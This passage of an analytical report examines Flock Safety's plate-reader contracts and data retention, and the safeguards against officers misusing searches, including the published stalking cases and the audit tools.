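Customers' cameras are an obvious source of pictures for training Flock's recognition software. Older contracts allowed this within limits. Flock's agreement with the City of Everett lets it anonymise the city's data and use the result for purposes including "the training of machine learning algorithms". Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025) defines anonymised data as data "permanently stripped of identifying details".

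The December terms had a section on training that let Flock use a small fraction of images. Flock had to remove metadata and identifying information and keep the images separate from other data, and it could not sell them or share them with third parties. The February terms no longer include this section.

That doesn't prove that Flock changed its practice. In March 2026, Flock Safety's plate reader policy still limited training to under 1% of images, stripped of identifying data. But a customer would probably find that policy harder to enforce than a clause in its own contract. The network makes roughly 20 billion scans a month, so if the limit applied to all of them, it would allow Flock to train on up to 200 million a month.

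It is also unclear how Flock could remove everything that identifies a car from a picture used to train a plate reader, since the software can't learn to read a blurred plate. Removing the time and place would protect drivers much more, because a plate number alone doesn't show where a car has been, although the background of the picture might.

Flock defends the perpetual licence as standard in the software industry and argues that its right to improve its products has to outlast any one customer's contract. This makes sense for a trained model, because Flock can't easily remove what the model learned from one town's pictures when that town leaves. The argument is weaker for keeping the pictures themselves, and the clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

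### Sale and disclosure

The February revision removed the sentence "Flock does not own and shall not sell Customer Data". Flock said the sentence was redundant because the contract permits only certain uses of the data, and selling it isn't one of them. That is a plausible reading of the contract, but deleting the only sentence that plainly ruled out a sale was an odd choice in a revision that Flock said was meant to clear up misunderstandings.

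Flock reversed course in August, when Haley (2026) announced in *Building on Trust* that the terms now make clear that Flock "does not and will not sell Customer Data", and said it never has. The new terms also classify Customer Data as the customer's confidential information. If Flock shares it in a way that neither the contract nor the customer allows, that is a *prima facie* breach, meaning Flock is in breach unless it can show otherwise.

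A ban on selling data still allows Flock to charge for access to it. For example, the subscription that Flock offered to police in Denton, Texas, would have given them access to other agencies' plate reads. Flock would presumably call this selling software, since those agencies had chosen to share their data. It differs from an ordinary data sale in one important way, which is that no data broker gets a copy. But the shared records were a large part of what Denton would have been paying for.

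The August terms also removed a clause that let Flock disclose a customer's confidential information when a government agency asked for it to address a risk of imminent harm to a person. Haley writes that the customer will now make that decision. This protects customers who don't want Flock to judge what counts as an emergency, but it can delay police. If they are looking for a kidnapped child at three in the morning, they may have to wake a homeowners' association board member to get the association's plate reads.

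The change doesn't protect data from a valid court order, which a contract between Flock and its customer can't override. Haley notes that the change also leaves separately negotiated contracts as they were, so an agency that signed the older clause allowing disclosure "for investigative purposes" may still be bound by it.

### When a customer leaves

Haley says the August terms clarify Flock's duty to delete Customer Data after a contract ends, but he gives no deadline. He also doesn't mention the perpetual licence. He was listing the most important changes, and critics had attacked that licence for six months, so he would almost certainly have said so if the new terms had removed it.

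The two provisions can both hold if Flock deletes a former customer's searchable records but keeps its trained models, and perhaps the pictures it trained them on. A town that wants Flock to keep nothing would need a clause that also covers training copies.

In August, Flock removed a restriction that had made it harder for cities to leave their contracts. Cities often sign for several years on the understanding that they can stop if the council doesn't provide the money. In February, Flock added that such a decision could not be based on "discretionary budget decisions", which describes almost any council vote against paying for cameras. Van Pelt warned that this could make a contract count as debt towards a city's legal limit.

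A council may never have seen these clauses. Van Pelt writes in *Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further* that a typical agreement consists of an order form, a master services agreement, a deployment plan and a schedule of reinstallation fees. The order form is the part that often appears in council minutes. It can refer to terms on Flock's website, which Flock can revise later.

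The drone terms in the City of Everett agreement exclude from Customer Data anything that Flock's services and hardware process or produce, as well as data "based on the usage of" them, and make all of it Flock's property and confidential information. The clause specifically mentions readings from radar and radio sensors, so it may have been meant mainly for technical data. But Flock's software also processes the drone's video, and the wording is broad enough for Flock to claim that too. A city that wants to own its drone footage should have the contract say so directly.

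### Flock staff and the cameras in Dunwoody

Some Flock employees need access to customer data to do their jobs. For example, an engineer trying to find out why a camera misreads plates has to look at its pictures. Flock Safety says the engineers it has designated to open police data are certified under the FBI's security rules for criminal justice information. Other designated staff can open the rest of the customer data.

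Flock's sales staff also viewed cameras in Dunwoody, the Atlanta suburb whose police shared their system with the company. Jason Hunyar, a resident, obtained access logs from January 2025 to March 2026 through public records requests and published his analysis as *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* According to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026), the records show that a business development manager viewed cameras at the Marcus Jewish Community Center on 23 July 2025, including ones in a gym and at the main pool. On 30 September, a vice-president viewed a camera labelled "Gymnastics".

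Flock confirmed to 404 Media that employees had used the cameras in sales demonstrations. It said Dunwoody belonged to its "demo partner program", in which cities authorise selected employees to show new products. Yet Flock stated on its website that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage".

Flock called claims of inappropriate conduct false and complained that people online were calling its employees predators for doing their jobs. The records are consistent with Flock's account on this point. The employees worked in sales, and Mayor Lynn Deutsch, who looked into the matter, learned that they had been preparing or making a sales pitch to another police agency. Parents still had reason to object, whatever the employees' motives, because Flock's staff had opened a camera in a children's gymnastics room to help sell software.

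Flock said it had the city's "explicit permission", but the arrangement had evidently not been made clear to the mayor. Deutsch said she was "concerned and perplexed" by the discovery and learned the reason only after asking for more information. Flock's defence also doesn't mention consent from the community centre. The centre had let police use its cameras, but that is very different from agreeing to appear in a sales demonstration.

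Deutsch said that the centre had received an apology and that Flock would no longer use Dunwoody for demonstrations. Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported that the council unanimously renewed its contracts in April 2026 after hearing about the new safeguards. Several speakers at the meeting criticised the decision.

Flock also said it would train employees to use only cameras in more public places, such as shops' car parks, for demonstrations. This would keep children's sports off the screen if employees follow their training. But several other cities belong to the programme, and people in a car park haven't agreed to appear in a sales pitch either. Flock could avoid this by filming its own premises or actors, though its demonstrations would lose the appeal of showing a real city.

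Flock deserves some credit for keeping logs that recorded its own employees, as it pointed out to 404 Media. Without them, Hunyar would have had little to find. But he found the viewings only because he requested the records and read them, months after the first viewing. A city can check its own logs the same way, but only Flock can count how often its staff open cameras across all its customers.

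State lawmakers have had trouble getting answers from Flock. According to *Flock Safety Faces New Questions After Lawmakers Spot Alleged 'History' of Contradictions* (Lucas, 2026), three Republican members of West Virginia's House of Delegates wrote a letter dated 3 September 2026 accusing the company of a "history of providing inaccurate information" to other governments. They threatened a subpoena if it didn't reply within two weeks. Haley replied that Flock always tries to give "full, complete, and truthful answers" and suggested a meeting.

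At the hearing on 9 November, Haley said he was "puzzled" by the tone of some lawmakers. Tristan Leavitt, a delegate, then asked his written questions aloud because Haley's opening statement had not addressed them. McElhinny also reports that Haley could not give even a range for the number of Flock cameras in the state, though he promised to find out quickly.

### Exposed cameras and the Bishop Fox review

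People outside Flock have also seen footage they weren't supposed to see. In December 2025, at least 60 of Flock's Condor video cameras were open to the internet, and reporters used some of them to watch people in public places, including themselves. Flock said the problem was limited and that it had fixed it.

A month later, in January 2026, Flock Safety responded to online claims that somebody had hacked it, calling them "false and/or misleading". Even if Flock is right, the Condor footage was still exposed, because the cameras were open and viewing them didn't require hacking.

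In February Flock announced that the security firm Bishop Fox would carry out its annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system to find weaknesses for its owner to fix. Flock's chief information security officer, Castaldo (2026), published a summary of the results in *Flock Security Testing 2026* on 22 September. The full report is available only to customers.

From 12 January to 27 March, the testers examined plate readers, movable video cameras, gunshot detectors, drone software, Nova, FlockOS, the mobile apps and Flock's cloud systems. Flock also gave them its source code, which made the test more demanding than an attack from outside.

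Bishop Fox found 36 problems. By September, Flock had fixed 24 of them, including both rated critical and all seven rated high, and the testers had confirmed the repairs. Castaldo lists another 16 as medium and three as low. He doesn't give a severity for the remaining eight, which may have been too minor to rate.

Someone who stole one of Flock's older plate readers could break into it and get at the limited number of images stored inside. Flock fixed this by adding Secure Boot, which lets the device start only with authorised software. Castaldo says thieves could never use a stolen camera to reach the images in the cloud.

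Flock decided not to replace its first-generation Falcon cameras, which run Android 8.1, an old version of Google's operating system. Castaldo argues that Flock's engineers know the system well enough to write security updates themselves. This can work, but the cameras will stay secure only if Flock keeps updating them for as long as they are in use. Flock's December layoffs could make that harder.

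Castaldo also writes that nobody outside Flock accessed customer data as a result of the testing. That statement doesn't cover the Condor cameras, which were exposed before the testing began. The findings are good evidence that Flock repaired the most serious weaknesses the testers found. Without the full report, residents can't tell what those weaknesses were or how long they had existed.

If a future exposure does cause harm, a customer may recover little from Flock. The February terms require Flock to carry $5 million of insurance against cyber incidents, but they cap its liability to each customer at 12 months of fees. Van Pelt reads the cap as applying even if Flock acted recklessly or on purpose. A town that pays $30,000 a year could recover at most $30,000, however much the breach cost it. Flock added an Information Security Addendum in August with further commitments to customers,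 but Haley doesn't mention any change to the cap.

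## How long the records are kept

Flock keeps a camera's plate reads for a week, a month or in some places up to a year, depending on the contract the camera's owner signed. Flock Safety's standard terms define the retention period as the time customer data stays in cloud storage, and each customer's order form sets the number of days. In *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?*, Colwell (2026), a senior Flock executive, explains that a rule in Amazon's storage system then deletes the data automatically, and says that independent audits verify the deletion.

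A 2025 version of Flock Safety's *Flock Evidence Request Policy* applies a standard retention period of 30 days to all customer data unless the contract sets another. That should include video and sound as well as plate reads, since all three count as customer data.

| Record | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reads in the cloud | 7 days by default since August 2026, 30 days before that; up to a year with approval | The customer, within state law |
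| Plate reads still on the camera | Up to 7 days, until the upload is complete | Flock |
| Condor video | 30 days unless the contract differs | The customer |
| Drone video | No single figure; 30 days in Commerce City, 60 in Berkeley's draft policy | The police department |
| Raven sound clips | No separate figure; the 30-day standard seems to apply | The customer |
| Audit logs | Permanent | Flock |

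The figure for the Condor fits what 404 Media found when dozens of these video cameras were open to the internet. Anyone who reached their control panels could download 30 days of footage. Flock's new seven-day default covers only plate reads, so a city that adopts it could delete a car's plate read after a week and still have video of a pedestrian on the same corner three weeks later.

Police in Commerce City, Colorado, record every drone flight, including training and demonstrations. They treat the video like body-camera footage and delete it after 30 days if it has no value as evidence, according to Denver7's *Commerce City police expands program with Flock as other communities cut ties*.

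Audit logs are kept longer than any other record in the table. Years later, a log can show that an officer ran a search, but the pictures the search returned will be gone unless someone saved them.

### The change of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 Langley announced that Flock was cutting its default retention period for plate reads from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current periods, so the change did not delete any records. At 20 billion scans a month, the network would hold about 4.7 billion plate reads at a time if every customer used the new default, rather than 20 billion under the old one. The number will fall that far only if thousands of existing customers switch.

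Langley's description of the retention periods that existing customers keep as "democratically approved" isn't true everywhere. Officials in Auburn, New York, acknowledged that the council had never formally authorised their original agreement with Flock, according to *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026).

Jurisdictions can still choose to keep records for 30 days or longer rather than seven, according to *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days* (Tsui, 2026). Agencies can keep them for up to a year with prior approval from an elected official or a governing body, according to *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Flock's evidence policy counts elected sheriffs among the officials who can approve this, so a sheriff can apparently approve their own request, while a police chief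 needs approval from a mayor or a council.

Cost may do more than the approval rule to keep retention periods short. Flock has charged some customers for longer retention, and *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), on EFF's Deeplinks blog, suggests that some cities won't want to pay. EFF also asks what would stop Flock from reversing its reforms. Only public pressure seems to prevent Flock from changing the default period, though a customer whose contract specifies seven days has firmer protection.

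Customers could already choose a short period before August. In June, the council in Fort Collins, Colorado, considered whether to stay at 30 days or go down to 21, 14 or seven, which would have required a contract amendment. The default matters because many councils never take up the question. Langley told the BBC that he used to doubt whether it was his job "to say how long data should be retained", but Flock had been setting the period for every customer that didn't choose one.

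### Periods in practice and in law

In an analysis for Pew, Seets found that 96% of 1,517 agencies with transparency portals stated there how long they keep records, according to *New York’s Flock camera debate turns to who can track drivers* (2026). The periods varied substantially. These agencies have only about 36% of the Flock cameras on the map Pew used, so the public has no portal to check for most cameras.

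Retention periods vary by city. Police in Oviedo, Florida, told their council four days after Flock's announcement that their plate reads stay searchable for 30 days, according to ClickOrlando's *Oviedo reviews Flock camera safeguards as opponents call for removal* (2026). Flagstaff's police cut their retention period from 30 days to 14 in late 2025, Michigan Public reports, but the contract still ended. In Durango, Colorado, a council member proposed a 72-hour limit in an ordinance she developed with the ACLU of Colorado, according to StopFlock's *Articles & Evidence*.

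State limits differ far more. Under the laws in force in 2025, New Hampshire required police to delete a plate read within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, matched a wanted or missing person's vehicle, or fell under one of a few other exceptions. Virginia allowed police to keep reads for 21 days, the limit Washington also adopted in 2026. Georgia, Flock's home state, allowed 30 months.

New Hampshire's three-minute limit is long enough to compare a plate with a hotlist but leaves no history to search, so police there could still find a stolen car but couldn't look up where a driver had been the week before. Georgia's limit hardly restricts Flock customers, because Flock itself keeps records for no more than a year.

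Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) notes that there is no consistent national framework. Lawmakers in New York are considering limits on retention, and a bipartisan group in Pennsylvania has announced a bill that would include them. Auburn's council, which voted 5–0 in August to end its contract, wants a retention policy in place before the city signs another plate-reader agreement.

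### What a week or a year of plate reads reveals

A commuter who passes four cameras on the way to work and the same four on the way home, every day of the week, would have their plate read eight times a day.

| Retention period | Stored reads | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 56 | The route to work and the usual hours; a trip to a clinic, but not whether it is a habit |
| 21 days | 168 | Three of each weekday, enough for a weekly class or religious service to stand out |
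| 30 days | 240 | Four or five of each weekday, and at least two of any fortnightly visits |
| 365 days | 2,920 | Monthly appointments, holidays, a change of job or home, perhaps the start and end of a relationship |

The last column assumes that some of the cameras are near the places in question. If they are all on the driver's route to work, even a year of plate reads mostly shows the commute.

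Records kept for only a week can still reveal something private, since one picture outside a clinic can do that. A seven-day limit mostly hides repeated trips. Deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, treated a man's several trips to Michigan as grounds for searching his car, and they would probably have seen fewer trips under a seven-day limit. In the Johnson County abortion case, the sergeant's first search covered one week and his second went back a month. If every agency had kept its plate reads for only seven days, the second search would have found nothing older than the first could.

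A short retention period does not stop someone who searches every week and writes down the results. The Inquirer reported on Marci Bakely, a woman in Georgia whose ex-boyfriend, a police chief, searched her plate hundreds of times and was charged with stalking. But a stalker who has to search weekly to cover a year leaves 52 entries in the audit log instead of one, which gives an auditor more to notice.

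### How far back police need to search

Flock's main evidence for the seven-day default is the share of searches that already happen within a week, which it has described in two ways. The ACLU (2026) quotes a company statement that gives the share as "roughly 90 percent of all searches". Langley's announcement gives it as "over 90% of searches without a full plate".

His version leaves out every search in which the officer enters a complete plate number. These searches are the most likely to go back a long way, because an officer who already has the plate often wants to know where the car has been. They also matter most for privacy, since they show one driver's movements.

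The difference could be large. If, hypothetically, half of all searches used a full plate and only half of those stayed within a week, the share of all searches staying within a week would be 70% rather than 90% (half of 90% plus half of 50%). Flock doesn't give the real proportions.

Fort Collins offers a rare check. Swoboda and McCambridge (2026), in *Flock Retention and Data Sharing*, a presentation to the council by the city's police chief and his assistant chief, counted how old the data was in about 1,900 searches from 20 April to 20 May 2026:

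| Age of the data searched | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| 0–7 days | 51.8% |
| 8–14 days | 6.3% |
| 15–21 days | 3.0% |
| 22–30 days | 38.7% |

This is far from 90% of all searches, but it could fit Langley's narrower claim because the count doesn't separate searches with a full plate from the rest. The count also covers only one department for one month.

The last row is weaker evidence for keeping data for 30 days than it first appears. If officers needed older data because some cases develop slowly, the numbers would probably fall steadily with age. Instead they fall to 3% and then jump to 38.7% just before the limit. The most likely explanation is that many officers set the search to cover the whole 30 days. A search like that would count in the last row even if the useful picture was from the day before. Finding out how long police need the data would require the ages of the plate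 reads that helped, which neither Flock nor Fort Collins has published.

Police have good reasons for wanting to keep records for more than a week. Swoboda and McCambridge explain that victims may report crimes late, that interviews and follow-up take time, and that detectives don't always get a case immediately. A family returning from a two-week holiday may report a burglary that happened ten days earlier, by which time every plate read from that night has been deleted under the seven-day default.

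In the Brown University case, the earliest sightings of the suspect's car were 12 days old by the time of the shooting. With a seven-day retention period, police would not have had those sightings, though the later ones might have been enough.

Critics are mainly concerned about drivers whom nobody suspects of a crime. The ACLU of Indiana argues that police can check a plate against a watchlist in seconds, so they don't need a record of everyone's trips to doctors and religious institutions. That is right about stolen cars and missing-child alerts, but it doesn't help with a burglary where police have no plate to check. The national ACLU recommends keeping records for 48 hours, which would help with crimes that people report quickly. EFF relies less on a particular time limit and wants police to get a warrant before they search past plate reads for a specific vehicle.

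Both camps tend to overlook that early deletion can hurt innocent drivers, who may need old plate reads to defend themselves. If police accuse somebody of a theft two weeks after it happened, the case file may include a picture showing their car near the scene, while pictures showing it across town an hour earlier may have been deleted.

### Evidence Mode

Flock's Evidence Mode feature will let police keep plate reads beyond the normal period for slow cases. Somebody must act before the data expires, so the feature would not help a family who return from holiday after that and only then discover a crime.

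How much data the feature will preserve is unclear, because Flock has described it in two ways. Langley wrote that detectives can preserve "specific ALPR data" for an active investigation, which suggests that they choose which records to keep. But the ACLU quotes the company as stating that "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved", which suggests that the search itself could preserve the data automatically. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that Flock will allow longer preservation for evidence tied to a case number, which is closer to Langley's version.

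Suppose an officer searches ten cameras for blue hatchbacks photographed over the past week and gets 200 pictures, one of which shows the right car. The ACLU describes very different things that could happen next.

- If Evidence Mode preserves only what police decide may be evidence, it keeps one picture.
- If it preserves every result, it keeps 200, and 199 of them show cars that have nothing to do with the crime.
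- If it preserves all the data that the search covered, it keeps about 385,000 plate reads, assuming that each camera makes the network's average of 5,500 a day.

Flock probably doesn't intend the last reading, since it would be expensive and would defeat the purpose of the shorter default. The middle one is more worrying because it fits the company's statement well. By the end of 2026, Flock will also require a case code for every police search except in emergencies. If a case code is enough to trigger preservation, the results of nearly every search would be kept, and Evidence Mode would become the normal way of storing whatever police look at.

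Langley gives no time limit for preserved data. It will go into "cold storage", "consistent with existing laws and policies". Cold storage is usually a cheaper archive for files that people rarely open. Data for a murder inquiry could stay there for decades. Customers that adopt the seven-day period get Evidence Mode free, and Langley doesn't give a price for anyone else.

Flock doesn't appear to have released the feature yet. Langley announced in August that it would arrive "in the coming weeks", and the same words were still in the version of Flock's page dated 11 November. In the meantime, a new customer that accepted the default would have had its data kept for seven days, and could have preserved records for longer only by exporting them by hand or asking Flock to preserve them.

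### What deletion does not reach

An officer who finds a useful plate read can export it as a PDF with a statement from Flock that certifies the image for use in court. Flock's evidence policy also describes how to download the details of search results as a spreadsheet. It provides a form for verifying pictures that police downloaded before the retention period ended, so Flock expects some copies to be kept after the originals are deleted.

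These copies are subject to the rules of whoever holds them. In a guide to evidence requests, Flock Safety advises agencies to follow their own policies when storing the records it releases. It also says it often begins preserving data within hours of a request. Before Evidence Mode, police could therefore prevent data from being deleted by asking the company.

Sharing plate reads increases the number of places where a copy can end up. In Fort Collins, the retention period has to be the same for the city's own police and for outside agencies, so nobody can search the city's reads in Flock after they expire. But an officer at an outside agency who exported a read before it expired still has the copy afterwards. Among the agencies in Pew's analysis that reported their sharing arrangements, the median had 217 partner organisations. A city that keeps its own records for only seven days may have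 no practical way of finding out what those partners have saved.

Shops and other private customers can also put plate reads into their own case files and hand them to police. Footage from a Flock drone may be stored in another company's evidence system, as Berkeley planned. Flock may have copies too. Flock promises in its evidence policy that after the retention period "all customer data" is hard deleted and no longer retrievable, but Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* allows the company to use a small share of images for machine learning.

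When Auburn's council ended its Flock contract, its resolution covered both the removal of the cameras and what to do with the existing records. The city can decide only what happens to the records it controls. The resolution doesn't require another department to delete any reads of Auburn drivers' plates it downloaded while it had access.

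## Who may search, and how searches are checked

Flock has about 140,000 active users, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Any police officer among them can look up where a car has been, whether it belongs to a burglar or to the officer's ex-wife. Deleting data early limits what either search can find. Flock and its customers rely on a series of checks before and after each search to distinguish police work from personal misuse.

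### One search, from login to review

Suppose a detective has the plate of the blue hatchback that left a burglary and wants to know where else it has been.

The detective needs an account, and the agency's leaders decide who gets one. Since the beginning of August 2026, Flock Safety has also required multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password, such as a code on a phone. This makes it harder to log in with a colleague's password. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times through another officer's account, so the log would have attributed the searches to the other officer.

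Some departments have closed accounts. Silva (2026) writes in *What to know about Flock Safety* that the sheriff in Hall County, Georgia, pledged after finding misuse to cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24 and to give those 24 special training. Milwaukee's police took access away from most of their officers. Detectives without an account can still ask a colleague to run a search, but the colleague then hears what it is for.

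Next, the detective states a purpose. According to the ACLU, Flock used to provide an open text box and later switched to a menu of offences. The reasons officers typed were often too vague to be useful to a reviewer. Choosing an offence type has been compulsory in California since December 2025, Flock told its customers there. A menu produces tidier logs, but the ACLU objects that it also shows officers who lack an acceptable reason which ones they can choose.

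By the end of 2026 the detective will also have to enter a case code, which links the search to a file in the department's own records. A supervisor can then open the burglary file and see whether a blue hatchback appears in it, a check that a word like "investigation" doesn't allow. The ACLU therefore seems too harsh when it treats the code as another version of the stated reason, which it says "failed miserably". The check still depends on someone opening the file. Flock Safety's announcement doesn't say whether the software will verify that the code is genuine or that the detective works on that case. In an emergency the detective can skip the code, and Flock will flag the search for review.

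Filters may exclude some other agencies' cameras from the search. Word filters in states such as California return no data for searches that mention immigration or reproductive healthcare. Under the offence filtering that Flock announced in August, a neighbouring town can allow only searches about violent crime and missing people, which would rule out a burglary search. But this filter relies on the offence the detective selects, and The Record found no explanation in the announcement of what would stop an officer from lying.

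Flock then returns the pictures and adds the search to the audit log. Oversight after that has depended almost entirely on the department. The Post found that many departments did little to oversee their officers' searches.

### What has changed since June

When BGR described the safeguards in June 2026, two of the most important, the case code and Audit Assistance, were optional for departments. Audit Assistance scans the audit log for suspicious behaviour, such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that policing experts and civil liberties advocates had singled out both features as changes that could help. On 13 August, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock said it would make both compulsory for police.

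| Control | June 2026 | Announced by August | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Not compulsory for everyone | Compulsory from the start of August | In force |
| Case code | Optional since July 2025 | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026, except in emergencies | Deadline not yet reached |
| Audit Assistance | Optional since April 2026 | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026 | Deadline not yet reached |
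| Automatic lockout | Not announced | Flock suspends a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them | Expected with the other changes by 1 January |
| Offence filtering | Word filters in some states | Agencies choose the offences for which outsiders may search | Available to police agencies |

More than a third of customers had voluntarily adopted Audit Assistance by August, but most had not. A version of Flock's announcement dated 11 November still describes the case code and Audit Assistance as future requirements. Apart from the new login, a department could therefore still be using Flock in December much as it did in June.

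On 2 December, Flock promised a product to address misuse. According to ABC News, the company has not explained how the product will work, so it is unclear whether it will go beyond the August changes.

Businesses and homeowners' associations, which the new requirements don't cover, remain a gap, as Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* points out.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

A police officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between 1 September 2024 and 30 June 2026, or slightly more than once a day. His department put him on leave, and he was arrested in August, Gioino reports. Flock had introduced Audit Assistance about two months before the last alleged search.

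The case of Marci Bakely in Georgia is better documented. The police chief of Braselton, her former boyfriend, looked up her plates and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes, and she took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for a tracker. When she pressed him, he said he had used a Flock camera and would never look again. She believed him until months later, when she entered her plate on the website Have I Been Flocked.

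She asked a court for a restraining order, but the judge refused because she couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing. The records that would have shown his searches as they happened belonged to the department he ran. He was arrested in November 2025 and died in April 2026, before a trial.

In a TED talk the same month, Langley brought up a case like this one and argued that the safeguards had worked because investigators used Flock's audit logs. The logs were useful as evidence, but it was the chief's victim who eventually read them, after they had recorded his searches at three in the morning for about 13 months.

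The Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. Flock was involved in 46 cases and its competitors in the rest. Reporters confirmed more than a dozen further cases in the days after publication.

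The longest list, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, has 90 entries, the latest from November 2026. The institute reviews media reports and public records, and includes a case only if it conclusively involves a romantic interest. Most of the entries are allegations, though some officers have pleaded guilty and one has gone to prison. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on his ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances, and a deputy in Indiana faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches.

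The list is less reliable on details. The institute says a case in Bonner Springs, Kansas, involved Flock, but the Post reports that the officer used a different system, ELSAG. Some dates are when the searches began and others are when the case became public, so they don't reliably show whether misuse is rising.

*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the institute's wider database had 170 incidents on 26 August, 57 of them in Georgia. The database also includes camera errors and misuse by people outside the police, so it shouldn't be used as a count of dishonest officers. Georgia's third of the total may also reflect how often its officers are caught more than how they behave. Several of the Georgia cases led to charges of misusing a plate reader system. But such misuse isn't a crime in itself in Idaho, where the attorney general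 declined to charge a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car hundreds of times.

Flock officials told the Post that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its users. Fifty officers out of 140,000 users would be one in 2,800, but that counts only those who were caught, and no one knows how many were not. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice thinks the known cases are "the tip of the iceberg", because victims reported most of them and departments found few themselves.

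Ian Adams, the criminologist who co-wrote the study of car thefts, told Fortune that anyone with police experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches", since other police databases, including the FBI's, had the same problem. That is a fair defence against the charge that Flock invented a new kind of misconduct, but it also makes it harder to understand why the company left the case code and the automatic review optional for so long.

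### Who noticed

For 17 of the 90 cases, the Institute for Justice makes clear what prompted the investigation:

- an audit in six cases;
- a victim's complaint or discovery in six;
- a journalist's inquiry in five.

Reporters at the Florida news outlet TCPalm noticed unusual patterns in search data from a sheriff's office. The office then found that a deputy had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

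The six audits give Flock's side some support, especially because four come from cases dated from May to August 2026, soon after Audit Assistance became available. The institute doesn't say whether those departments used the tool. But police in Savannah, Georgia, who fired six employees in August, said Flock's voluntary audit function had alerted them. Flock also wrote in August that Audit Assistance reviews had been associated with the arrests of several officers in recent weeks.

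Audit Assistance therefore catches some people. The ACLU replies that nobody independent has evaluated it, and that arrests alone can't show whether it finds 95% of the officers who misuse the system or 5%. The ACLU is right, but Flock could partly address this fairly easily by letting outside researchers run the tool on the old logs of officers who have since admitted misuse, and count how many it would have flagged and how early. This wouldn't reveal how many unknown cases the tool misses, but if it failed to flag the known ones, it clearly wouldn't be good enough.

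Such a test would also have to measure false alarms. A detective looking for a kidnapper may search for one plate 20 times between midnight and dawn, which looks much like stalking in a log. With automatic lockout, Flock could suspend the detective's account mid-case until an administrator reviewed it. If Flock makes the tool less sensitive to avoid this, it may miss an officer who looks up his ex-girlfriend's plate every Tuesday afternoon. Langley says the lockout will use "defined criteria" but doesn't say what they are.

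Two audits in Georgia show that a count of flagged searches is hard to interpret by itself. Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged 0.07% of them, or about 79. The Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 and flagged 85, or 11%. Atlanta's officers may be more careful, but the two reviews more likely used very different standards for what to flag. Neither figure is a rate of misuse, because Hall County later linked some of its 85 searches to murder investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders, and Atlanta was still investigating its flagged searches in November.

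### Who reviews the reviewer

Audit Assistance sends its warnings to the agency's own administrator. This should work in a large department with an internal affairs unit, but it works badly if the person running the searches is in charge. In a small town, an administrator who receives a warning about the chief may well have to report it to the chief. The institute's list includes the police chiefs of Braselton, of Sedgwick in Kansas and of Creve Coeur in Illinois, as well as the Idaho sheriff. The Creve Coeur chief allegedly also told other officers to track his ex-wife.

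Flock could send warnings about senior officers to someone outside the department, such as the city manager or the state police. The August announcement does not provide for this.

Administrators can also misuse the system. An internal investigation at the University of Georgia's police department found that an IT employee with administrative access had made 85 unauthorised searches. He was looking into a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, ABC News reports, but he wasn't authorised to conduct investigations.

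In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, says supervisors should compare the stated reasons for searches with the case files and audit searches at random times. He says they should look especially for searches not linked to a case, officers' searches for their own cars, and searches for plates belonging to partners, exes or relatives, above all outside working hours. He argues that the certainty of review deters officers more than the severity of the punishment does.

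Most of this checking takes staff time, which Flock can't supply. The software can pick out a plate that an officer searched 40 times, but it may not show that the car belongs to the officer's ex-wife. A colleague who reads the log may recognise the name at once.

### Transparency portals

Residents can do some of the checking themselves if their police publish enough information. Flock offers agencies a transparency portal for this purpose. A typical portal shows the number of cameras and, for the past 30 days, the number of vehicles detected, searches and hotlist alerts. The agency decides whether to have a portal and what to add to it.

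Almost all of the 1,517 agencies in Pew's November 2026 analysis state their retention period on their portals, but Pew found large differences in how open agencies are, as *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* explains. Agencies that publish a portal are probably more open than the rest. Roughly 22% to 30% of Flock's police customers have one, based on a total of between 5,000 and 7,000 customers, depending on the source.

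On 28 August 2026 the ACLU of Rhode Island found portals for 18 municipalities in the state and none for three others that had used Flock. Eight of the 18 did not list the agencies they shared data with. Newport had listed hundreds in April and then removed the list. The Tiverton police department's own policy required a portal, but the department turned it on only after the ACLU pointed out that it was missing.

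The portals were also hard to find. In May 2026 they stopped appearing in the first six pages of Google results, so ACLU staff tried guessing the addresses. Flock's site blocked them for 24 hours after several guesses. The staff suspect a deliberate effort to hide the portals, but they have no evidence of who was responsible and concede that the block may be an ordinary defence against bots. A change in how the pages appear to search engines could explain the missing results without any intent to hide the portals.

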